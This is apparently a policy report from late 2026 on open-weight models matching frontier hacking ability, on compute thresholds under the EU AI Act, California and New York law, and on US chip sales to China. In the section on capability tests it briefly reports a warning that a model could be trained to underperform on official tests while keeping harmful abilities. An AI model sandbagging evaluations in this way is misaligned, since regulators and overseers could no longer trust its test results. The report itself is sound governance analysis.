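The extra training raised the score by 57 points without the cuts and by 48 with them, so about five sixths of the gain remained. General practice at programming and long tasks seems to have produced most of the gain, as Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5. The cuts could also affect only what Moonshot added after pre-training. Whatever K3 had already learned about hacking was in its weights, which have been public since the summer.

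Even the small effect of the cuts is uncertain. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), so the test probably has 21 tasks or some multiple of 21. If it has 21, the cuts lowered the model's score by two tasks, and if it has 42, by four. Either difference could be due to chance unless Moonshot ran every task many times.

The 81% can't be compared with a score for Mythos Preview. Moonshot wrote the test, and it couldn't run Mythos Preview on it because Anthropic gives that model only to selected organisations. The test also differs from the one in K3's technical report, where K3 solved 39% of the tasks. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's skills frank and unusual, but notes that it appeared in a launch post and that outsiders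 couldn't check the numbers until the weights were public. Moonshot had promised to release them by 4 November. The joint British and American assessment covers the original K3, and its finding of 0 out of 41 probably doesn't hold for K3.1 Pro, which scores more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's own test.

Lambert pointed out on 6 October that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its weights came out. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. But a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but it happened in August, before GLM-5.3's weights were available.

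### What the lag implies about compute

GLM-5.3 came out a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its weights were published a little over six months after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, in February. Both delays fall within the 4 to 7 months that AISI had measured before anyone knew whether open-weight models could reproduce the April jump.

Better methods alone save little compute in so short a time. The table shows how much they save at three of the yearly rates discussed earlier, and how long a follower would need at each rate to make up a fiftyfold or hundredfold compute disadvantage. K3 is roughly that far behind Mythos if K3's pre-training took 10^25 FLOP.

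| Yearly fall in compute needed | Saving in 4 months | Saving in 7 months | Time to make up 50-fold | Time to make up 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 57-fold | 3.8-fold | 11-fold | 1.0 years | 1.1 years |

If all developers had the same methods and worked independently, followers 4 to 7 months behind would need nearly as much training compute as the leaders. At the threefold rate, they would need more than half as much. K3 was almost certainly trained with much less, yet it came close to Fable 5 in general ability about five months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos. At the threefold and tenfold rates, the lag explains at most a fourfold saving, leaving a factor of about 13 to 70 unexplained.

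Part of that factor may come from error in the estimate for Mythos, which rests on guesses about how many of Anthropic's chips the run used. The indices may also understate the difference between the models, since K3 did worse on the hardest questions than on everyday work. If the accusations of distillation are right, distillation must account for some of the factor. Skill may also account for some, given the finding that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result. These explanations overlap, and the published evidence isn't enough to divide the factor among them.

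For hacking, the evidence suggests more clearly that the size of the pre-training run is not the deciding factor. K3 and K3.1 Pro share the same pre-training, but K3 scored 33% on Moonshot's test and K3.1 Pro scored 81%. The extra reinforcement learning also took compute, though Moonshot says only that the amount was substantially larger than K3's. But Moonshot could not build a single complete exploit for Chrome in July, and three months later it had a model that was far better at hacking, without pre-training a new base model. Other developers can now start from K3's weights and attempt the same.

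Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have lengthened the lag much. An open-weight model nearly equalled it at building exploits within the usual time, although Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos. Developers trying to catch up had other American models to learn from, and they knew from the announcement that the skill was achievable. The restriction did give organisations with access about five months to look for flaws before anyone could download a comparable model.

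## Compute thresholds as stand-ins for capability thresholds

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its test results, but most laws on advanced AI apply to models based on their training compute. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models with far less compute than Mythos, so it is important to know whether these laws still cover the right models.

### How developers set capability thresholds and test for them

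Developers set their capability thresholds in published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower level. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such capability tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

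These judgements depend on tests of a finished or nearly finished model. A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions two attempts to make assessments more demanding. When OpenAI assessed its open-weight gpt-oss models, it looked at how further training could increase their dangerous abilities and asked outsiders to criticise the assessment. METR, an independent evaluation group, judged the risk of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max partly by projecting the abilities of the company's next models. Brundage and colleagues also complain that developers' frameworks often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk, and that developers are vague about how well their safeguards work.

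Anthropic's most important decision about hacking in 2026 was to withhold Mythos Preview, and it made that decision outside its formal policy. By November it was offering one underlying model as two products, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos 5.2. Both come from the same training run and so have the same training compute, which means any rule about who gets which version has to be based on abilities and safeguards.

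### Why a regulator might start with compute

Test results come too late for some purposes. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it, and a thief could have stolen the weights as soon as they existed. But a developer can calculate a run's compute before the run starts, and if the law requires notice at that point, the regulator has months to prepare.

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for using compute as a stand-in for capability in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Calculating a model's training compute costs almost nothing, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. They argue that a threshold is hard to evade because a developer that uses less compute to stay under it will usually get a weaker model. Since using more compute also costs more, a high threshold spares small companies.

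They use compute only as a first filter and don't claim that it measures danger well. Under their scheme, developers above the threshold must tell the regulator what they are doing and test their models properly, and the test results determine which safeguards they need. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, provided that the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

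Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that if regulators dropped compute thresholds and measured dangerous abilities directly, every new model would need expensive tests, which large companies could afford but many startups could not. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can't be measured until after release.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act uses two compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes about that much compute. The provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most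 advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk", such as a threat to public health or security large enough to affect the EU market. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks on it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt a provider from these duties.

A provider can challenge the presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the procedure, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that this deadline may fall before training ends. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The extra duties stop from the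 day the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results, the size of the model and the number of business users. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

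Companies that modify someone else's model mostly avoid a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, such a company becomes a provider only if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. DeepSeek's further training of V3 into R1 added about 6%, and Applied Compute's one-day adaptation of K3 added less than 1%. If K3 took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in all, another company could add about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost some $6 million at the rental prices used earlier, without taking on those duties. The rule keeps ordinary fine-tuning free of paperwork, but it would also exempt a company that used all of that added compute to train the model to attack software.

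The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A model withheld from the public may still fall under the Act (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*), because the Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally in a process essential to a service it sells.

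In the United States, only state laws now set compute thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover the same models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the broader bill New York's legislature first passed also had a test based on training costs above $100 million, which the final version dropped. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements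 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also give New York's financial regulator broad power to write further rules.

| Rule | Figure | What it triggers | Status and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Enforceable since August 2026; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
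| California, SB 53 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework | In force; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Published safety protocols | From January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notice of planned training, reports on security of weights, results of safety tests | Revoked |

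The American penalty figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which also reports that the amendments cut New York's maximum penalty from $30 million. These penalties are small for a company that may spend a billion dollars on one training run.

President Biden's order of October 2023, the last entry in the table, was the first of these rules. It covered planned training runs as well as finished models, so the government would have heard about a model like Mythos before Anthropic trained it. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The state laws that followed kept the 10^26 threshold but have no separate one for biological models.

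### Access before release in the United States

After the revocation, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order created no licensing requirement. That month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Also that month, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

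Developers can't look up the criteria that bring a model under this system. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The known cases involved the newest models from two leading American companies, which suggests that officials select models based on their abilities and who made them, rather than on a public FLOP threshold.

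Officials who can choose freely which models to review don't have to wait for a model to cross a threshold, and they can ignore a large model that worries nobody. But a developer can't tell in advance whether it will need their approval, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies alike. A voluntary framework is also unlikely to reach a foreign developer that publishes its weights, such as Moonshot. And because officials' access is timed to a model's release, they may get it after the company's own staff have been using the model for weeks.

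### The dispute over compute as a proxy

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made an early and influential case against the whole approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Ansari summarises it, she argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes over time and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Much of the risk comes from how people use a model after training. She also argues that any fixed threshold could quickly become obsolete.

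Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects what the thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. They have a point, because the errors she describes would defeat a rule that banned every model above a line, but a filter only has to include the dangerous models among those it selects for testing. Missing a dangerous model is much worse than selecting a harmless one, though. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some testing and paperwork, whereas nobody has to examine a dangerous model below it, and nobody can withdraw that model if its weights are public. Hooker's objection is therefore still serious if many dangerous models fall below the line.

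Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill whose threshold he had criticised. The report takes a position close to Heim and Koessler's, concluding that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and may work best as a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues are less confident than Heim and Koessler that compute figures can be checked, since an outsider can repeat a safety test but may need access to the developer's machines to confirm how much compute the developer used. Companies decided for themselves whether an earlier AI rule in New York covered them, and there was little sign that they complied.

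A stronger challenge comes from changes in how developers train models. Epoch AI, in an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, points out that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act. As GPT-5 showed, reasoning training has since weakened the link between total compute and ability. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, scored 48%. On hard maths problems the scores were 95% and 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. By the published Chinchilla formula, spending that 10% on more pre-training would have cut the reducible loss by only about 1.5%:

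1 − 1.1^−0.154 ≈ 0.015

Some of o1's improvement came from extra inference compute. Either way, the two models would have almost the same total under a law that adds up training FLOP. That total usually leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model and the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The EU does count compute used to generate training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 came to about a quarter of its pre-training budget.

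Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. In 2024, later training usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general model. They also worried that regulators would have to recalculate the figure every time another company fine-tuned a model. The first reason no longer holds. K3's reinforcement learning may have taken about 40% as much compute as its pre-training, on the rough estimate given earlier. If Moonshot pre-trained K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, the model is just under the EU's threshold by Heim and Koessler's count, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but over it by the EU's own count, at about 1.4 × 10^25. The EU's one-third rule largely addresses their worry about fine-tuning, but it misses most modifications.

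Epoch AI answers its own criticism by saying that the most advanced abilities will probably keep appearing first in models with the largest compute budgets. A regulator can still use a rough measure to decide which models to examine. This is a good defence of thresholds as a warning of new abilities. Mythos Preview, the first model to cause this kind of alarm about hacking, would have exceeded every threshold in the table. The defence does not extend to later models that can reach the same ability within months using much less compute.

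### Dangerous models below the line and harmless ones above it

The table puts some of the models discussed earlier on either side of the two main lines.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No | Among the largest biological models of 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.8 × 10^24 | No | No | 65.9 on the index that Scher used |
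| GPT-4 | Over 10^25 | Yes | No | 21.5 on the same index |
| Kimi K3 | 1 to 3 × 10^25 | Probably | No | Close to the best American models in general ability |
| GPT-5 | About 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | OpenAI's leading model of 2025 |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Went on general sale without comparable alarm about hacking |
| Mythos Preview | 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 | Yes | Yes | Withheld because of its hacking ability |

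GPT-4 is above the EU's compute threshold and the DeepSeek model is below it, even though the DeepSeek model scores three times as high. A new model with GPT-4's compute and abilities would count as a systemic risk until its provider showed otherwise, while one like the DeepSeek model would not, unless the Commission designated it.

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses more models. K3, which was trained with at most a third of that compute, completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is far better at hacking and uses the same pre-trained base. If that base took 10^25 FLOP, the later training would have to use another 9 × 10^25 to reach the threshold, more than twenty times the rough estimate for K3's own reinforcement learning. Moonshot hasn't published how much compute the later training used, but K3.1 Pro most likely doesn't count as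 a frontier model under California's or New York's law. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 was below the threshold too, but OpenAI still counts as a frontier developer because it had trained GPT-4.5.

Evo 2 probably falls outside the EU rules for another reason. It outputs DNA sequences, so it probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model, regardless of its training compute. It would have been well above the compute threshold for biological models in the revoked American order.

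Harmless models above a fixed compute threshold will become more common as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its median projection for the start of 2030 was 235 models, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. The median total roughly doubles each year, so developers would release an average of more than two such models a week in 2029.

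The projection includes only notable models, such as those that researchers cite often or that set a record, and it counts all versions built on one base model as one. A regulator might therefore have to deal with several times as many. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle a large number of models or raise any compute threshold over time.

### Moving the figure

By mid-2025, France and Germany had asked for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the figure without a new law, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

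Heim and Koessler would raise the threshold if experience shows that models of a given size pose little risk, or if it starts to cover companies that can't afford to comply. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. To keep covering models as generally capable as Mythos, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP by early 2028 or by spring 2030, depending on which of the earlier estimates of progress is right. The regulator would have to choose between these dates with poor evidence on the rate of progress, and each reduction would cover many more models that pose no danger.

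Lowering the compute threshold far enough to stop small harmful models would affect a large part of the economy. Puri compared the four harmful campaigns described earlier with five ordinary uses of AI, which were recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls, detecting spam, and training a system that recommends products. All five needed more compute than any of the campaigns. With the compute used for one typical academic experiment, someone could generate hundreds of millions of fake images, words or other pieces of content.

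Puri's comparison is mostly about the compute needed to run models, so it applies most directly to limits on chip access. But training thresholds have the same problem. GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model in AISLE's test, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A training threshold low enough to include it would be close to the 10^23 FLOP that the EU uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP.

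### A line that follows the largest runs

A regulator could instead set the line at, say, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. The number of models above it would stay manageable. Epoch AI found that three notable models were above such a line in a typical past year, and its median projection for 2030 is eleven.

However, a line set at a tenth of the record would rise quickly. The largest known run in mid-2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, the line would be at 2.5 × 10^26 in mid-2026 and about 1.2 × 10^27 in mid-2027. By then a new run the size of Mythos would fall below the line, and more developers would be able to afford one.

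On Transformer's argument, if regulators test the largest models and find nothing dangerous, they can safely raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. Once they find a dangerous capability, they have to keep watching for it in smaller models, which a rising threshold no longer covers. Transformer deliberately sets that problem aside.

### Adding capability tests

Lawmakers could also name the ability they are worried about. Some versions of SB 1047 covered models above a compute threshold and also any model of *similar ability*. Such a clause would cover K3.1 Pro if somebody tested it, and Transformer defends the clause as a useful "fudge". The EU can similarly designate models below its compute threshold, but the Commission has to notice the model first.

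Some of these tests are now cheap enough to weaken the argument that only large companies could afford them. At list prices, ten full attempts at AISI's network test cost about $850 with one of Anthropic's Opus models and $12 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A regulator could run this test on every well-known open-weight model. But designing a good test still requires experts, and tests for biological risk are harder to automate.

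The more difficult problem is whether the tests can be trusted. Bommasani and colleagues see promise in thresholds based on tests, but ask which tests are reliable enough to use in law. Puri warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests while keeping its harmful abilities. Developers can't understate their compute in this way, although they can hide some of it. Tests also can't trigger every rule, because a developer that learns only after training that its model is covered can't go back and follow rules about its training data.

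### Counting inference

None of the thresholds in force counts inference compute, the compute used to run a model. Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to get a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, and using far more inference compute than usual, which needs no extra training.

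Adding inference compute to the total would not close the gap. In the earlier example, a model like A.X K2 used about 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP to attempt one task a hundred times. That is less than a millionth of its training compute, so the total would barely change, even though the repeated attempts might turn failure into success. The developer also can't know beforehand how much inference compute a user will choose.

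Ansari proposes placing duties on companies that run models for others, such as cloud providers. These companies could identify their customers, keep records, watch for misuse and cut off access. For fifteen of the twenty measures Ansari reviews, the necessary technology is already in commercial use. But a cloud provider handles far more requests for inference than for large training runs, and checking individual requests intrudes much more on privacy. None of the measures is adequate against a state that runs its own models. They also do little about someone who downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it at home.

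### Regulating by developer

Epoch AI suggests that regulators could look at whole companies, which would avoid some disputes over which FLOP to count. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing whole companies because a model can do harm through internal use and much of the risk depends on how well the company protects its weights.

California and New York already do some of this through their revenue test. It keeps the heaviest duties away from startups, but Bommasani and colleagues had advised against ordinary measures of company size because small companies, such as DeepSeek, can make very influential models. A developer with $400 million in revenue could train a model larger than Mythos and still not have to publish a safety framework. A test based on AI research spending would fit the risk better, though a company that copies others cheaply could still fall below the threshold.

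Brundage and colleagues choose which companies to audit by their systems' performance rather than by training compute. They define a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of general tests. K3 clearly qualifies, though no FLOP threshold in American law covers it. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, which suggests that most leading open-weight models would qualify too.

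They acknowledge that lawmakers usually prefer thresholds based on compute or revenue, which are easier to administer and let companies see in advance whether they are covered. The number of systems within a year of the best could also change sharply if progress sped up or slowed down. A narrow model such as Evo 2 may do badly on every general test and still be dangerous in its own field. They suggest separate thresholds for such models, each tied to one kind of risk.

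## Rules that depend on compute being scarce

A reporting threshold can be useful even if compute is only a rough guide to danger. California's law can miss Kimi K3 and still be worth having if it catches the next model like Mythos. Export controls and limits on training require a closer link between compute and danger, because they deny people compute to keep them from getting a dangerous model. They fail if those people can train the model with the compute they have left.

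Export controls can still partly succeed. A rival is less of a threat if it gets its model a year later or can run only a few copies of it. A worldwide ban on large training runs has less room for partial success, because one dangerous model trained below the limit would defeat it.

### Huang's argument for selling chips

Huang's argument in the April interview has three steps:

- China already has enough compute to train a model with the abilities people fear.
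- Withholding more chips therefore can't keep such a model from China.
- Selling chips to China benefits the United States, because it supports an American industry and keeps the world's developers on American technology.

Huang did not want to sell China everything. He would keep Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, for the United States. When Patel asked about cyberattacks, Huang said governments and researchers should talk to China and agree not to use AI for them.

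K3 largely confirms the first step for models like Mythos. But training a leading model takes more and more compute. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a country with just enough chips to train a leading model in 2026 will need five times as much computing power to train one in 2027.

The second step assumes that Huawei would make up for whatever Nvidia doesn't sell. When Patel asked why he believed this, Huang pointed to the size of the Chinese chip industry. Patel objected that two of Huang's claims were incompatible: that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were better, and that China would do exactly the same without Nvidia. Huang saw no conflict, because a buyer without a better choice takes the only one available. That explains which chips Chinese companies buy, but it doesn't show that they end up with as much compute. If Huawei already sells every chip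 it can make, a Chinese lab that can't buy a thousand Nvidia chips can't get two thousand extra Huawei chips to replace them.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same criticism more harshly in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, although he owns Nvidia shares and is therefore arguing against his own financial interest. He calls the claim that China has all the chips it needs "Obvious Nonsense", since Chinese labs are visibly short of compute. In the interview, Huang said that China has empty data centres with power. Patel argued that, if so, chips are the only thing missing, and every chip Nvidia sells there adds its full capacity.

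### Whether the sales benefit the United States

Nvidia is growing quickly without China. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China. Huang also told Patel that demand exceeded what suppliers could make. Mowshowitz concludes that, while the shortage lasts, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies.

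Huang's better argument is about the long run. He describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, chips above it, and models and applications further up. He thinks the United States should try to win every layer. If Chinese developers write their software for Huawei's chips, their free models will run best on those chips. As the models spread to India, Africa and the Middle East, Huawei's chips could spread with them.

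Patel replied that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without locking customers in. He also doubted that chips made on a 7-nanometre process could compete abroad with Nvidia's, which would soon be several generations ahead. Huang answered that computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands, because programmers build on what they already know. Mowshowitz thinks it matters little whose chips run a model if the model and its applications are Chinese. He also predicted that China would block Nvidia's sales if they threatened Huawei.

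Events have mostly gone the way Mowshowitz expected. President Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, but seven months later Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). American reluctance doesn't seem to explain the low volume, because Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

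Meanwhile, China was deciding on imports case by case. The first deliveries to the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent came only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), and by then Chinese chips had taken most of the market. By 18 November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). Huang was out of office at the time, but he has since returned and defended the permitted sales before Congress, so the halt may not last.

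Allowing sales has therefore done little to keep Chinese developers on American chips. Huang could reply that the permission came too late. He told Patel that earlier controls had already sped up China's chip industry and pushed its developers towards their own designs. Nobody can know whether Huawei would have stayed small if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China all along.

### What each added chip buys

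Patel's argument, by contrast, doesn't depend on a threshold. Each added chip helps a lab train a better model, train the same model earlier, or run more copies of it. If American labs reach a dangerous capability first, defenders have time to prepare.

The rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier give a rough idea of how much sooner a lab with more chips can train a given model. Doubling its training compute gains it nearly eight months at the threefold rate, three to four months at the tenfold rate, and two months at the 57-fold rate. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months, so a doubling could in principle remove much of the gap.

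This calculation assumes that compute is the lab's only constraint, and K3 is a reason to doubt that. Moonshot got close to the leaders with a small fraction of the compute that Mythos probably took, so better methods, better data and perhaps Claude's answers must account for much of K3's performance. A lab that already copies well may gain less from extra chips than the calculation suggests.

Sales on the scale that Washington has approved would still be significant. James reports that ByteDance and Tencent may each buy up to about 100,000 H200s, although most of them must stay outside the mainland. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so at 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, one company's allowance could do this much in 90 days:

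100,000 × (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

This is 10 to 30 times the compute likely used to pre-train K3 and more than half the lower estimate for Mythos. A Chinese company with that many chips could attempt training runs that Moonshot could not, so Patel is right that compute still matters to a country that has passed Huang's threshold.

### A thousand copies or a million

Once a rival has matched a model, compute limits how much the rival can do with it. Patel's example was that a million AI hackers are far more dangerous than a thousand. K3 shows roughly what the difference costs. It has 104 billion active parameters, so an agent that writes 50 tokens a second needs:

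2 × (104 × 10^9) × 50 ≈ 10^13 FLOP per second

Chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If an H100 runs at a tenth of its top speed, or 10^14 FLOP per second, it can serve about ten agents. The table uses an assumed price of two dollars per chip per hour and leaves out the compute the agents need for reading, which can be considerable.

| Agents working around the clock | H100s needed | Cost per year |
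|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | $1.75 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $1.75 billion |

A well-funded criminal group could pay for a thousand agents. A million agents would take about a tenth of the AI chips China had at the end of 2025, and companies there already need those chips for paying customers. Moonshot had a finished model to sell but paused new subscriptions because it lacked compute. In July Huang told Axios that "Free AI should be great for chips", because cheap models bring in more users and each user needs computing power.

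The number of copies of an agent matters more for some attacks than for others. Once one agent has written an exploit for a popular program, anyone can copy it for free and use it on every machine that runs the program. Breaking into a company's network takes new work each time, because every network has its own layout. A million agents could attack thousands of companies at once, while a thousand agents would have to choose their targets. More agents can also search more code for flaws, though they will increasingly find the same ones.

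It is very hard to prevent someone from running a few copies of K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes if each is stored in four bits. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so about a dozen of them can hold the model and leave some memory for running it. Since K3's weights are public, the person running it could be anywhere, and controls on exports to China would not stop a criminal who rents twelve chips in Europe. Export controls do more to limit what a state can do with a large share of its country's chips.

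### What a lead of some months is worth

Patel thought the main benefit of American compute was that Anthropic reached Mythos first and could let defenders repair software before rivals had a similar model. He imagined a delay of about a month, but OpenAI was selling a comparable model to the public after about three months, and a comparable open-weight model could be downloaded after five.

Defenders evidently used the time, judging by the figures given earlier for flaws found with Mythos and flaws made public. But a flaw stops being useful to attackers only when someone has written a patch and the people running the software have installed it, and neither figure measures that. The figures therefore don't show whether defenders closed most of the holes that GLM-5.3 could have found in September, or only a small share.

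Publishing a patch can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. Models in the ExploitBench test get this kind of help, and with it Mythos Preview built complete attacks on 18 of 41 flaws. An organisation that installs patches slowly may therefore be in more danger after many flaws are discovered than it was before.

The lead also helped some defenders much more than others. Only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos by the summer, and most software makers did not. In July, Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* reported that Huang wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos to "everyone", because "open models are available anyhow". He also called the Chinese open models "excellent", said American companies should use them, and argued that outside researchers make open models safer by finding their weaknesses.

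That last reason was premature. K3, the model that had caused the panic, could not build a single complete attack on ExploitBench when the British and American governments tested it. Huang's claim became roughly true in early September, when Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights. Selling Mythos to everyone in July would have helped the software makers Anthropic had left out, but also given attackers the same help two months early.

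A head start helps defenders most when their repairs last. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD will not come back once maintainers have fixed it, so removing old flaws is a permanent gain. But new code brings new flaws, and a stronger model may find old ones that Mythos missed, so defenders need a fresh lead with each generation of models. Pilz and colleagues also warned that in biology there may be no repair to make.

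Export controls explain only part of the American lead. Chinese labs would probably be somewhat closer with more chips, as Moonshot's president has implied. But they were only four to seven months behind with far less compute, which suggests that defenders would lose months of lead time rather than years if much of the American compute advantage disappeared.

### The American rules in December 2026

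American rules on selling chips to China have changed direction several times. The government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It allowed sales of the H200 that December, but still bans sales of Blackwell chips.

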